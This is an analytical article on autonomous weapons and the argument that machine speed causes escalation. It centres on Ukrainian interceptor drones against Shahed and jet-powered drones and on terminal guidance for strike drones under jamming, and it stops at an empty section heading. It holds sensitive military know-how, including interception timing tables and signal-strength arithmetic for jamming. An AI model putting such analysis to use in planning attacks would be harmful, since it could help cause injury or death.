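# Autonomous weapons, machine speed and escalation in drone warfare

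## What an autonomous weapon is and what the argument from speed claims

A crew in a pine forest in central Ukraine launched a lightweight replica of a Shahed, the explosive drone that Russia flies into Ukrainian cities, and sent an interceptor drone called the P1-Sun Long after it. The interceptor's software detected the replica long before the pilot could and marked it with a green square on the pilot's screen. The pilot steered closer, set the software to follow the target and let go of the controls. Once the interceptor was near enough, the pilot pressed a button that sent it at the replica.

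*Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* (Varenikova, New York Times, 2026) describes this demonstration. The software performed most of the task, but the pilot still made the decision to attack. Many analysts expect machines to take over that decision too, because machines react faster than people. They also warn that if two armies both let machines decide, a local fight could grow into a larger war before anyone had time to stop it. Testing that argument requires an agreed definition of "autonomous", because people use the word for everything from a drone that holds its own altitude to one that picks its own targets.

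### A definition by function

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input. The definition does not depend on the weapon's shape, size or computing technique. Anews, a Turkish news outlet, points out in an explainer that many military drones are not autonomous weapons, since an operator may make every targeting decision remotely, and that some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence. With any autonomous weapon, the person who activates it may not know precisely what it will hit, or when or where.

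Most of the difficulty in defining an autonomous weapon comes from the word "selects". *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs American practice, contrasts autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones, which attack only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. So an operator who picks out one Shahed and launches an interceptor at it is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while an operator who launches the same interceptor to destroy any Shahed it meets is using an autonomous one, though the two flights might look identical from the ground. The department counts even homing missiles that lock on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews fire them so that the seeker, when it switches on, will most probably find only the targets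 the operator had in mind.

Governments have discussed a shared definition of autonomous weapons for more than a decade without agreeing on one, mainly in a group of experts that meets in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The December 2025 draft of the group's *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025) described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. Delegates had already spent a great deal of time on this wording. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025), a report for the disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will, recounts that some delegations took "identify" to mean matching an object on the battlefield to a stored description of a target, while others took it to mean writing that description in the first place. On the second reading, a weapon would have to devise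 its own target descriptions to meet the definition, which would exclude many existing designs.

The other disputed word was "lethal", which China, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among those who wanted to keep. Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway were among those who thought it unnecessary. Opponents of the word argued that killing is an effect of a weapon's use and that the laws of war don't distinguish between lethal and non-lethal weapons. The dispute matters for drone warfare because an interceptor that destroys an uncrewed drone kills nobody, so a strict reading of "lethal" could exclude it from any future rules. Under the December draft, a system still fits the description even if its use causes no loss of life or a person set the target's parameters beforehand.

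The disagreement over wording is about scope, since the rules would not cover anything outside the definition. The International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), called the later draft's version "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it. The document list of UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that the chair was still circulating suggestions on that paragraph on 31 August 2026. Four days later the group adopted its report by consensus. According to a United Nations transcript, however, the agreement covers elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so states have a working description but are not bound by it.

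### Six steps, and who takes each

Military writers break an attack into steps: detecting an object, identifying it, tracking it, deciding to attack it, striking, and assessing whether the strike worked. Engineers can automate any one of these steps and leave the others to people.

In the forest, software handled detection and tracking. Software can also identify targets. Ukraine's Avengers platform analyses drone and camera feeds and identifies up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. The platform does not fire weapons, and people check the targets and allocate the munitions. Terminal guidance automates the strike by steering a drone over the last stretch to a target that a person has usually already chosen. Assessment could in principle use the same image recognition as identification, applied to pictures taken after the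 explosion.

"Delegation" here means handing a machine the decision to attack a particular target. The Department of Defense allows software in a semi-autonomous weapon to acquire, track, identify and prioritise targets, time the shot and guide the weapon to the target, provided the operator chooses the target. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that one company's system automates 95 percent of an interception, as Varenikova reports, but it is not an autonomous weapon by the functional definition because an operator still selects the target and authorises the attack before the system takes over. According to Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, it was already feasible in 2017 to turn a remotely controlled drone into one that fires whenever a simple pattern-recognition program finds a match. Such a drone would be crude in nearly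 every respect, but no human would make the decision to attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in that decision. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack, as the pilot of the P1-Sun Long did. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks without approval while a person watches and can stop it. The Cipher Brief places Ukraine's Octopus interceptor in this category, which its makers built to find and destroy incoming drones without anyone approving each intercept. With a human out of the loop, no person approves the attack or can stop it. Altmann and Sauer note that some defences against missiles and mortar shells have long had such a setting, because an incoming round may leave no time for anyone to react.

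In practice, the first two positions differ when the person does nothing: the attack does not happen if the person is in the loop, and goes ahead if they are on the loop. Supervision therefore depends on having time to intervene. The Department of Defense requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a supervisor who needs ten seconds to understand a screen cannot do that in an engagement that lasts five. A person who is formally in the loop may also contribute little to the decision. An operator who has to review more targets than anyone could examine may start accepting whatever the software proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

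Out-of-the-loop defences have existed for years, but Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, both members of a group that campaigns for robot arms control, give the usual reason for treating autonomous weapons as new. The older systems stand still or sit on ships and trailers, fire at objects, and repeat pre-programmed actions within narrow limits of time and place. Altmann and Sauer call these systems "automatic" and keep "autonomous" for weapons that move through open, changing surroundings for long periods and attack many kinds of target, including people. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since a defence that automatically shoots back at the source of incoming fire already does not fit easily into the "automatic" category.

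American policy draws a similar line for a different purpose. Autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense waives that review for supervised systems that protect crewed bases and vessels against objects arriving too fast or in too great a number (saturation). The 2012 policy already permitted such systems for crewed installations and platforms, though never to select humans as targets, and the 2023 text adds the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. All of these systems are still autonomous weapons by function, but the exemption rests on a judgement that they are predictable enough to need less scrutiny. Interceptor drones are hard to classify under this distinction because they shoot at objects, as a ship's defences do, but leave their base and fly over open country.

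### Escalation and crisis stability

Escalation is a rise in the scale, scope or kind of violence, including the step from crisis to war. It can happen without anyone wanting it, in two ways. Accidental escalation follows from an act nobody intended. Altmann and Sauer imagine a drone swarm that mistakes sun glint for the flame of a rocket and fires without orders. Inadvertent escalation follows from an intended act that the other side sees as more serious than it was meant to be. For example, a government might send drones to attack a radar because it guides enemy air defences. If the enemy also relies on that radar to warn of a nuclear attack, it may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming, even though the drones did exactly what the government wanted.

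Crisis stability, an idea from nuclear strategy, is the condition in which neither side in a crisis feels pressed to strike first. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in 1985 that a weapon is destabilising if it adds to the incentive to attack, and especially to attack quickly, before leaders have gathered reliable information and weighed their options. Missiles that carried several warheads had this effect during the Cold War. They increased fears of a first strike, which created pressure to launch on warning, within the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads could land.

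Governments also escalate on purpose, and Altmann and Sauer think autonomous swarms would encourage that too, because swarms spare the attacker's soldiers, cost little and are hard to defend against. Those reasons would hold even if the machines reacted no faster than people, so they are a separate case against autonomous weapons and do not support the argument from speed.

### The argument in four links

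Reduced to its steps, the argument from speed runs as follows.

1. Faster machines win engagements.
2. The side that waits for people loses, so both sides delegate.
3. Delegated systems then interact faster than people can intervene.
4. Local fighting thereby becomes a wider war.

The conclusion needs all four links, and each could hold while the next one fails. For example, armies might delegate widely to machines, yet clashes between those machines might stay small.

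The argument that faster machines win starts with the radio link. A remotely controlled weapon sends its picture to an operator, waits for a decision, and receives a command back. Altmann and Sauer put the communication delay at up to a few seconds and the operator's thinking time at up to a few minutes. A weapon that needs no operator avoids both delays. Faster targets also leave less time to respond. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that quicker Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile fire groups, the gun crews that shoot at drones from vehicles, from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Combat reporting can help assess the argument from speed if it shows how long each step of an attack takes. Removing the human decision matters a great deal if that decision is the slow step, but much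 less if the weapon spends most of the attack flying to the target.

The best-known statement of the claim that rivalry will lead both sides to delegate comes from Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense. In March 2016 he said that the United States would not give machines lethal authority, except against things that move faster than humans can react, such as cyber attacks. He then acknowledged that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, can show under which assumptions such a rivalry ends with both sides delegating. The weapons armies have fielded are also relevant evidence, but only if we know why they were built, because a drone made autonomous to resist jamming or to make up for a shortage of operators is not evidence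 of a race for speed. Jamming can cut an operator's radio link however fast the enemy is. SkyFall, the maker of the P1-Sun Long, told Varenikova that it can build 50,000 interceptors a month and that training enough pilots is the harder problem.

Altmann and Sauer describe a mechanism by which machines act too fast for their supervisors, and say it would not take effect against an enemy without autonomous weapons. Their case is a severe political crisis in which two swarms are deployed close together. Each side's control software must respond within a split second to signs of an attack, by evading or perhaps by firing back before its drones are lost, and a malfunction or an unexpected manoeuvre could look like such a sign. Neither army can test its software against the enemy's beforehand, so the nearest evidence comes from automated systems in finance and air defence that have already acted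 faster than the people watching them, and from experiments that set one program against another.

The last step in the argument, from a fast fight to a big one, depends on whether people still have time to find out that something has gone wrong. American and Soviet early-warning systems produced several false alarms of nuclear attack. Each time people double-checked and held back, which they could do because missiles took at least ten minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Advocates of the argument fear a "flash war", named after stock-market flash crashes, in which automated forces fight each other with no time for such checks. The fighting could then grow in two ways. The machines themselves could carry it to new targets and places, or they could do a few seconds of damage and stop, and political leaders could then choose to answer with something larger. Experiments with software bear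 mostly on the first possibility. The relevant evidence for the second comes from wargames, in which people play out a crisis and decide how to respond, and from how governments have responded when one state's drones were shot down by another or strayed across its border.

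## Drone against drone over Ukraine: how an interception runs and where time is short

Ukraine started using interceptor drones largely because missiles cost too much to use against Shaheds. In *Ukraine's Drone War*, Kasapoğlu (2026) prices a Shahed at $20,000 to $30,000 and the most advanced missile for the American Patriot system at about $3.7 million. An interceptor from the P1-Sun family, which includes the P1-Sun Long, costs about $1,000, according to a Reuters figure cited in OKDIARIO's *Ukraine's cheap interceptor drone, nicknamed 'the little bird'*.

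The Ukrainian military began to deploy interceptors widely in August 2025. People flew them, and they had no AI on board. Most interceptions still seem to work that way. SkyFall counts dozens of AI-assisted strikes on Shahed-type drones between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall. These figures come from Low (2026), *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier*, a blog post that reprints Varenikova's report in English.

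### From radar cue to impact

A radar detects the Shahed first, and the crew receives its approximate area, height, speed and heading. This narrows the search, but someone still has to find the drone, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект допомагає знищувати "Шахеди"* (2026). Ukrainska Pravda's *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs* (2026) describes a crew of three or four: a pilot, a navigator who follows the target's movement, a technician who prepares the interceptor and an engineer who fits the warhead.

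People also carry out the launch. A crew in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms* says it takes roughly 30 seconds. That presumably assumes everything is already in place, since the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 15 minutes for deploying the Sting, an interceptor from the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets. The navigator then directs the pilot as he flies towards where the Shahed should pass. In ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026), a pilot named Oleh says he has about ten minutes "for everything" once the interceptor takes off.

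On an ordinary interceptor, the pilot now has to spot the Shahed on a camera feed, often at night. The P1-Sun Long's software spots it for him. SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of interceptions because it could never fly enough decoys for the training. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology hub, says dozens of companies train their systems on the same videos. SkyFall claims a detection distance of up to a kilometre, depending on the optics, in RBC-Ukraine's *SkyFall презентувала перехоплювач "шахедів" P1-SUN Long із вбудованим ШІ* (2026), but the same outlet's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026) gives 800 metres. The software runs on a standard processor, which helps SkyFall keep production steady while graphics chips are scarce.

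Once the pilot can make out the target's shape, he lets the software lock on and follow it. He later orders the attack and the software completes it, as in the forest demonstration. The interceptor either rams the Shahed or explodes beside it, and the damaged drone usually loses a wing, its engine or another critical part and falls, according to LB.ua's *Не балістикою єдиною* (2026).

The order to attack depends on where the wreckage would fall as well as on confirming that the object is a Shahed. The crew that spoke to UNITED24 Media tries to let a Shahed fly past populated areas before hitting it, and a pilot who sees houses below can delay the strike.

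### The 95 percent claim and automatic launch

Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, made his claim about a different system, developed by the start-up MaXon. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that this system automates 95 percent of the cycle "from launching the drone to destroying" a Shahed. The operator watches the tracks of incoming drones, selects one and gives the command to engage. The software then flies the interceptor to the area, recognises the Shahed through the camera, locks on and attacks. The ministry says the system has passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. According to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*, the system draws on the country's radar network and the operator can cancel the attack at any moment.

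The pilot of SkyFall's P1-Sun Long approves the interception late in the flight, after seeing the target's shape, while MaXon's operator approves it early, from a radar track on a screen. MaXon's software later checks whether the object in front of the camera is the right one. Both systems appear to be semi-autonomous, but for MaXon's that depends on the radar track and the camera leading to the same object. If they don't, the operator can cancel, but only if he notices the mismatch in time.

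The ministry does not explain how it arrived at 95 percent. MaXon's system cannot yet start a launch by itself, but SkyFall says it is testing interceptors that stand ready and take off automatically after a radar detects an attack. A human can still decide whether to attack after an automatic launch, provided that the interceptor can return to base. The Sting, for example, returns if another drone has already destroyed its target. According to Particle News' *Ukraine demonstrates AI-assisted interceptor drones*, a Brave1 representative told the Japanese news agency Kyodo that Ukraine plans to use fully autonomous navigation and terminal engagement more widely by the end of 2026, but this timetable is unconfirmed.

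### Seconds at the end, minutes at the start

A pilot who waits until the final approach to approve the interception has only as long as that approach lasts. That time equals the distance at which the camera picks up the target, divided by the speed at which the gap between the two drones closes. This closing speed is the sum of their speeds when they fly towards each other and the difference when the interceptor chases from behind.

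Suppose the target flies at 50 metres per second, the interceptor flies at 83, and the interceptor's camera picks up the target at 1 km. In a head-on approach, the gap closes at 133 metres per second and the drones meet after about 7.5 seconds. In a tail chase, the gap closes at 33 metres per second and the interceptor takes about 30 seconds to reach the target.

Published speeds for the propeller-driven Shahed are close to that example or somewhat higher. NDTV's *Game Of Drones* gives a cruising speed of about 185 km/h, and Defence Blog's *Ukraine's drone hunters can't keep up with Russia's fastest drones* gives 200 to 250 km/h. SkyFall claims up to 310 km/h for the P1-Sun interceptor in Censor.NET's *Ukrainian P1-Sun interceptor drones destroy more than 3,500 Shaheds in six months*. Russia also flies jet-powered versions, the Geran-3, Geran-4 and Geran-5, which average 450 to 500 km/h according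 to LB.ua. The same article says an interceptor must be at least 25 percent faster than its target, so the last two rows below assume one that is exactly 25 percent faster.

| Target | Interceptor | Head-on, from 1 km | Tail chase, from 1 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahed, 185 km/h | P1-Sun, 310 km/h | 7.3 seconds | 29 seconds |
| Shahed, 250 km/h | P1-Sun, 310 km/h | 6.4 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Jet drone, 450 km/h | P1-Sun, 310 km/h | 4.7 seconds | never catches it |
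| Jet drone, 450 km/h | 563 km/h | 3.6 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Jet drone, 500 km/h | 625 km/h | 3.2 seconds | 29 seconds |

With a detection distance of 800 metres, all the times in the table fall by a fifth. The times are also based on both drones flying straight.

Seven seconds is enough for a pilot who already expects a Shahed to press a button, but it leaves him little time to check if he is unsure. Thirty seconds is comfortable. Automating detection gives the pilot more time to decide. If he had to find the target by eye and first saw it at 300 metres (an illustrative figure), he would have about two seconds head-on and nine in a tail chase.

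The operator's decision delays the attack only if he is still undecided when the interceptor is ready to strike, because the interceptor keeps closing on its target while he thinks.

The last kilometre is also a small part of the whole flight. If a Shahed is 40 km away and heading straight for the launch site at 185 km/h, the crew needs a little over five minutes to intercept it, with 30 seconds for the launch and 4 minutes and 40 seconds for the flight. The final approach takes seven seconds of that. Almost all of the time is spent flying, so faster judgement than the pilot's would barely shorten the interception.

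The tighter time limit can come at launch. A P1-Sun can work up to 34 km from its launch point, according to RMF24's *Strąca drony uderzeniowe, ma dużą skuteczność. Ukraina prezentuje broń na Rosjan*. If a Shahed flies over the crew at 185 km/h, they have roughly four and a half minutes to launch before it is about 14 km away and the interceptor can no longer catch it within range. Against a Shahed at 250 km/h, the deadline is a little over a minute and a half. The climb to the 4 or 5 km at which Shaheds often fly would shorten both deadlines. Automatic launch could save useful time.

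An interceptor that is only slightly faster than its target has almost no hope of catching it in a chase, however quickly the crew reacts. A Ukrainian quoted by Defence Blog gives the example of an interceptor flying at 310 km/h behind a Shahed flying at 300 km/h. If the chase began in Kharkiv region, it would probably end in Cherkasy region, but the battery would run out before then. At those speeds, the interceptor needs six minutes and 31 km of flight to close a gap of one kilometre, which is nearly the P1-Sun's whole reach.

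### Jet-powered drones and the longer race

Jet-powered Shaheds best support the claim that speed removes people from the decision. A pilot who misses an ordinary Shahed can turn and chase it, but most interceptors cannot catch a jet-powered one from behind, so the crew has to put the interceptor in its path and usually gets one pass.

Kyrylo Liukov runs the unmanned technology department at the Prytula Foundation, a Ukrainian charity that buys equipment for the army. He told RBC-Ukraine, in *Повітряний терор*, that multicopters can exceed 400 km/h but then have much less useful time in the air. He sees maximum automation and better detection and cueing as the only way forward. His argument and the approach times in the table support automating the flight and the search. They don't show that a machine must choose the target, because a person can do that from the radar track before the approach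 begins.

Early results suggest that people can stay involved even against jet-powered drones. Wild Hornets reports that its newer Sting S shot down about ten Geran-4s and several Geran-5s in September 2026, mostly under remote control. SkyFall claims that its P1-Sun Jetkiller, which reaches 370 km/h, has shot down more than ten jet-powered targets. On 28 September an interceptor bought by the Prytula Foundation hit a Geran-5 flying at 425 km/h at an altitude of more than 3 km. These are mostly manufacturers' claims, and in October RBC-Ukraine's *Авіація, РЕБ і перехоплювачі* still described kills by new interceptors as isolated.

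Estimates of the jets' speed differ widely, so slower interceptors may have made some of their kills because the jets were flying more slowly than the higher estimates. The maker of the Zorelit v5, an interceptor that reaches 416 km/h, puts the Geran-4's cruising speed at only 320 to 350 km/h. At top speed, the Zorelit would take about 55 seconds to catch a target flying at 350 km/h from 1 km behind.

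LB.ua reports that Russia turned to jets after twice changing the altitude of its Shaheds. They first flew low, but Ukraine's mobile fire groups made that dangerous, so Russia sent them higher. Interceptors could reach them there, so Russia brought them down to very low altitudes, where terrain hid them and interceptors lost a stable radio signal. Once Ukraine fixed the radio coverage, Russia launched more jets, which fly above the fire groups' reach and too fast for most interceptors. It launched about 350 in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), a Censor.NET summary of Texty's data journalism. By September the monthly total had passed 2,700, according to RBC-Ukraine.

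Both sides are trying to build faster drones, but each advance takes weeks or months of engineering and production. By April 2026 an EU-backed programme had awarded twelve grants of €150,000 for interceptors faster than 450 km/h, but manufacturers concentrated on simpler designs for the ordinary Shaheds arriving every night. By August four Ukrainian companies had jet-powered interceptors, though none was near mass use. Russia is constrained too, because its jet drones depend on engines from China.

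RBC-Ukraine reports that Russia has also begun to fit Gerans with jammers against interceptors. Crews say that Russia sends more drones in bad weather, when wind makes interceptors hard to control and rain affects their cameras, electronics and radio links. Crews have less time to recognise and hit drones launched from close range at towns near the front. DroneXL's *Ukraine Is Scaling Up Interceptor Drones* (2026), citing The Economist, reports that Russia is also testing swarm tactics that break existing targeting algorithms.

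The risk that a jammer will cut the pilot's link is a reason to put more of the final steering on board, even for a slow target, but a pilot may still need to watch the picture because some formations confuse recognition software.

Russia also arms some of its drones. New versions of the propeller-driven Geran-2 can carry portable anti-aircraft missiles or R-60 air-to-air missiles. LB.ua reports that Russia is developing a Geran-5 with larger R-73 missiles, and a version of the Geran-5 that a Su-25 attack aircraft can launch. These missiles mainly threaten the helicopters and jets that Ukraine sends after drones.

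Less public information is available about Russia's interceptors than about Ukraine's. Ukraine began using small first-person-view drones against Russian fixed-wing drones in 2023, and Russia did the same four months later, according to Radio Svoboda's *Український план боротьби з «Шахедами»*. Europa Liberă Moldova's *Cum să dobori o mie de drone „Shahed"?* reports that Russia has been copying and developing the technology quickly since then. Russia has also published a video in which one ZALA Z-61 reconnaissance drone supposedly dodged sixteen Ukrainian interceptors. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) suggests that the footage combines several drones at different times and places, and notes that the clips usually stop just as the interceptor arrives.

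A person may also be controlling a Shahed that dodges. SkyFall describes Shaheds with tail cameras for manoeuvring and Starlink satellite terminals, and RBC-Ukraine reports that Russia uses relay stations and mobile masts in Belarus to control drones. So when an interceptor pursues a manoeuvring Shahed, people may well be piloting both. The argument from speed depends on two automated systems reacting to each other, and most of these encounters are not yet that automated.

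### What the 33,000 figure counts

Ukraine's interceptor drones destroyed more than 33,000 Russian drones in March 2026, according to the Ministry of Defence's *A record 33,000 enemy UAVs were destroyed by interceptor drones in March*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026) reported the number as a monthly record and attributed it to the minister. The ministry's list of types includes Shaheds as well as the lighter Gerbera, the cheap Molniya attack drone, ZALA and Orlan reconnaissance drones, and "others".

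The total cannot consist mainly of Shaheds, because Russia launched only about 6,500 long-range drones that month, according to Ukrainian air force data in the Arizona Daily Star. More than 1,000 of those got through. Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief, gave a far smaller March figure of more than 2,300 aerial targets, up 55 percent on February, as Khomenko (2026) reports in *Ukraine Shot Down 2,300+ Russian Targets in a Month*. His February count for interceptor drones was just over 1,500, according to Ukrinform's *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*, and a 55 percent rise from there gives about 2,300. Both March totals are therefore probably counts of interceptor kills, with the larger one covering a much wider range of small drones near the front.

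An independent dataset fits that reading. Andrew Perpetua's analysis group collected 22,054 cases of Ukrainian interceptors downing Russian drones, of which 1,257 were ordinary Shaheds and ten were jet-powered, according to Focus' *Як збиватимуть реактивні "Шахеди" з швидкістю 800 км/год*. Shaheds were therefore just under 6 percent of the total. If the ministry's 33,000 had the same mix, about 1,900 would be Shaheds. The estimate is rough, since an open-source collection may over-represent the interceptions that units like to publish.

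Interceptors have nonetheless become central to the defence against Shaheds. Colonel Yurii Cherevashenko, who commands Ukraine's unmanned air defence, credited them with about 30 percent of all the drones Ukraine destroyed (Romanenko, 2026, *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones*). Around Kyiv, they made more than 70 percent of Shahed kills in February. By September, according to LB.ua, Ukrainian defences were bringing down about 90 percent of Russia's propeller-driven long-range drones and decoys, the great majority of them with interceptors.

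Results against jets improved over the autumn. RBC-Ukraine puts the share of jets stopped in early autumn at 55 to 60 percent. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's figure for October as 66 percent, compared with 89 percent for conventional Shaheds. UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones* gives the General Staff's figure for 22 to 28 November, when jets made up nearly 60 percent of launches, as 77.4 percent. Single nights vary a lot. By the morning of 29 November, with the overnight attack still under way, Ukraine had confirmed only 55 of 93 jets as downed or neutralised, according to UA.News' *On the night of November 29, air defense forces shot down* (2026).

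This improvement cannot all be credited to interceptors, because the figures cover every kind of defence, including aircraft, missiles and electronic warfare. RBC-Ukraine attributed the earlier rate mainly to aircraft and missiles. Defence24 thinks better use of interceptors very likely explains the November gains, but acknowledges that Ukraine has not disclosed how it achieved them. All the official rates come from one side in the war.

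### How many crews a raid needs

An attack by many drones can overwhelm crews that would have had plenty of time to deal with each one separately. If 100 targets arrive each hour and each takes a crew 10 minutes, the defenders need 1,000 crew-minutes per hour. One crew supplies 60, so at least 17 crews must be working at once. This minimum assumes that targets arrive evenly, every crew can reach every target, and nobody misses.

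A weekly average greatly understates how many crews Ukraine needs, because Russia attacks in waves. Russia launched about 2,500 drones between 11 and 17 May 2026, according to 24 Kanal's *З червня 2026 року Україна збиває дедалі менше російських дронів* (2026). Spread evenly over the week, that is about 15 an hour, which two or three crews could handle. But Ukraine's military intelligence estimates that Russia could launch as many as 1,500 in a single raid this autumn and winter, LB.ua reports. A raid of that size would require 25 crews if it lasted ten hours, at 150 drones an hour, and 50 crews if it lasted five.

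Misses and wasted flights mean that even more crews are needed. Syrskyi's figures for February give about 6,300 sorties for 1,500 kills, or 4.2 sorties per kill. At that rate, if every sortie takes 10 minutes, 100 targets an hour require 70 crews. Not every sortie without a kill is a miss, because some interceptors return after another crew has hit the target and some never find one. SkyFall, the manufacturer, claims 80 to 100 percent effectiveness for the P1-Sun, and one satisfied crew interviewed by UNITED24 Media claims about 95 percent. Given those sources, Syrskyi's ratio is a safer basis for planning how many flights a defence will need.

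Distance also adds to the number of crews Ukraine needs. LB.ua counts hundreds of interceptor crews in the country, well above a requirement of 17 or 70, but they have to be spread over roughly 600,000 square kilometres. A crew with a reach of 34 km covers about 3,600 square kilometres, so covering the whole country would take more than 160 positions, even if the circles fitted together without gaps. With three shifts a day, that is almost 500 crews, most of them waiting for a drone that never comes within reach. Ukraine does not have to cover all of its territory, but it cannot be sure which route a raid will take.

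When the defence ministry met interceptor manufacturers in spring 2026, the agenda included pilot training and a shortage of ground control stations. Jet-powered drones will add to the demand for crews and equipment. Ukraine's Council of Armourers, an industry association, calculated in RBC-Ukraine that raising the share of these drones shot down from 55 to 75 percent would take about 550 more kills a month, and that would require thousands of interceptors and hundreds of trained crews.

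Remote piloting eases part of the problem without making the weapon more autonomous. In March 2026 pilots of the Litavr interceptor shot down a Shahed from a remote command post, the first such kill, according to a post by Alexander Kamyshin that UNITED24 Media (2026) published. SkyFall says a pilot in Lviv or London can fly a P1-Sun launched from any prepared site. A pilot in the west who would otherwise be idle can then help during a raid on Kharkiv. Someone still has to prepare the interceptor at the launch site, and the pilot needs a dependable connection.

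Letting one person control several interceptors would make a larger difference. A pilot now flies one mission at a time, and SkyFall is developing a system in which one operator controls ten interceptors. If software did all the flying and a person needed 30 seconds to examine and approve each target, 100 targets an hour would take one operator 50 minutes. A second operator would make the load reasonable. Most of the saving in crew time comes from automating the flight, and a person can still decide whether to attack.

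### Which decisions a person can keep

Kasapoğlu calls the war in Ukraine "hyperwar", in which the advantage goes to the side that detects, decides and strikes faster than its enemy can respond. Interceptions partly support this. A faster airframe helps a great deal, and early detection and a quick launch extend the area a crew can defend, but the speed of the human decision has mattered much less. Kasapoğlu himself credits Ukraine's success at sea partly to satellite links that kept operators in control of its naval drones, because people could adapt sooner than anyone could develop and certify a fully autonomous system.

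A human operator can approve the choice of target before launch, usually with minutes to spare, and review it while the interceptor flies out. Against a propeller-driven Shahed, the operator can also approve the final attack after seeing the target, which is easy in a tail chase and somewhat rushed head-on. In a head-on pass against a jet-powered drone, detection at one kilometre leaves three to five seconds. That may be enough time to cancel an attack already approved, but it is too little to settle a real doubt. The operator cannot usefully control the last corrections before impact, which software already makes.

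SkyFall's managers and Ukrainian commanders still insist on human confirmation, which Varenikova, in the article that Low reprints, considers an ethical limit and no longer a technological one. The shortage of operators puts more pressure on that rule than reaction time does, because Ukraine needs many crews at once even when each crew has enough time. But giving each operator ten interceptors to solve the shortage could create a new problem of reaction time. If all ten picked up their targets at once, the operator would have about three seconds for each in tail chases and less than one in head-on approaches. At that rate he would probably accept whatever the software had marked. Approving every target before launch, as MaXon's operator does, avoids the rush, but the operator then has to choose from a radar track and leave the final check of the target to the software.

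## Autonomous strikes on soldiers and vehicles: what has been reported and how well it is supported

The best-known reports of drones choosing their own targets concern attacks on the ground, mainly because both armies try to jam the radio link between the drone and its pilot. Speed is a less important reason, since soldiers and trucks move far more slowly than a Shahed and buildings do not move, so a pilot who attacks them usually has time to decide.

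### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

Many of the small drones that attack soldiers and vehicles are first-person-view (FPV) drones. The pilot watches video from a camera on the drone and sends commands by radio. A jammer drowns out those commands with noise on the same frequencies.

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. Suppose the pilot is 10 km from the target, and a jammer beside the target transmits as powerfully as the pilot's controller. When the drone is 1 km from the target, the pilot is nine times as far away as the jammer, so the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong at the drone. At 500 metres, it is 361 times as strong. Radios can hop between frequencies, and hills and buildings change the numbers, but the pilot's disadvantage grows as the drone nears the target.

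Terminal guidance removes the need for a link over that last stretch. The pilot marks the target on the screen, and the software stores its appearance, searches for the same object in each new video frame and steers the drone towards it. Once the software has locked on, the drone continues even if the jammer cuts the link. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), a paper from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says that such software can stay locked on even if the target moves.

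This helps only if the software locks on before the link fails. A drone that loses its link 1 km out, but must be within 300 metres to recognise a target, has nothing to follow for 700 metres. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a paper from a Washington think tank, reports that recognition ranges had grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in ideal conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War in May 2025 said that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres and that the drones had trouble following moving ones. By October 2026, Radio Svoboda quoted praise from the front for software that detects a target a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it.

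Jamming further from the target can cut the link before the pilot has a target on screen to mark. The head of another Ukrainian manufacturer said in the summer of 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. A drone that loses its link this early is useful only if it can find its own way to an area, for example by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain. If the link is still down when it arrives, only the software can choose what to attack.

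Terminal guidance therefore gradually becomes target selection as the pilot's instructions become less specific. A pilot may mark one truck on the screen, send the drone to attack the truck parked at a certain crossroads, or tell it to attack any truck within two kilometres. Under the American directive's definitions, the first drone is semi-autonomous and the third is autonomous. The second is harder to classify, since a different truck may have parked there by the time the drone arrives. The flying and the image recognition could be much the same in all three cases.

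### What the hit rates measure

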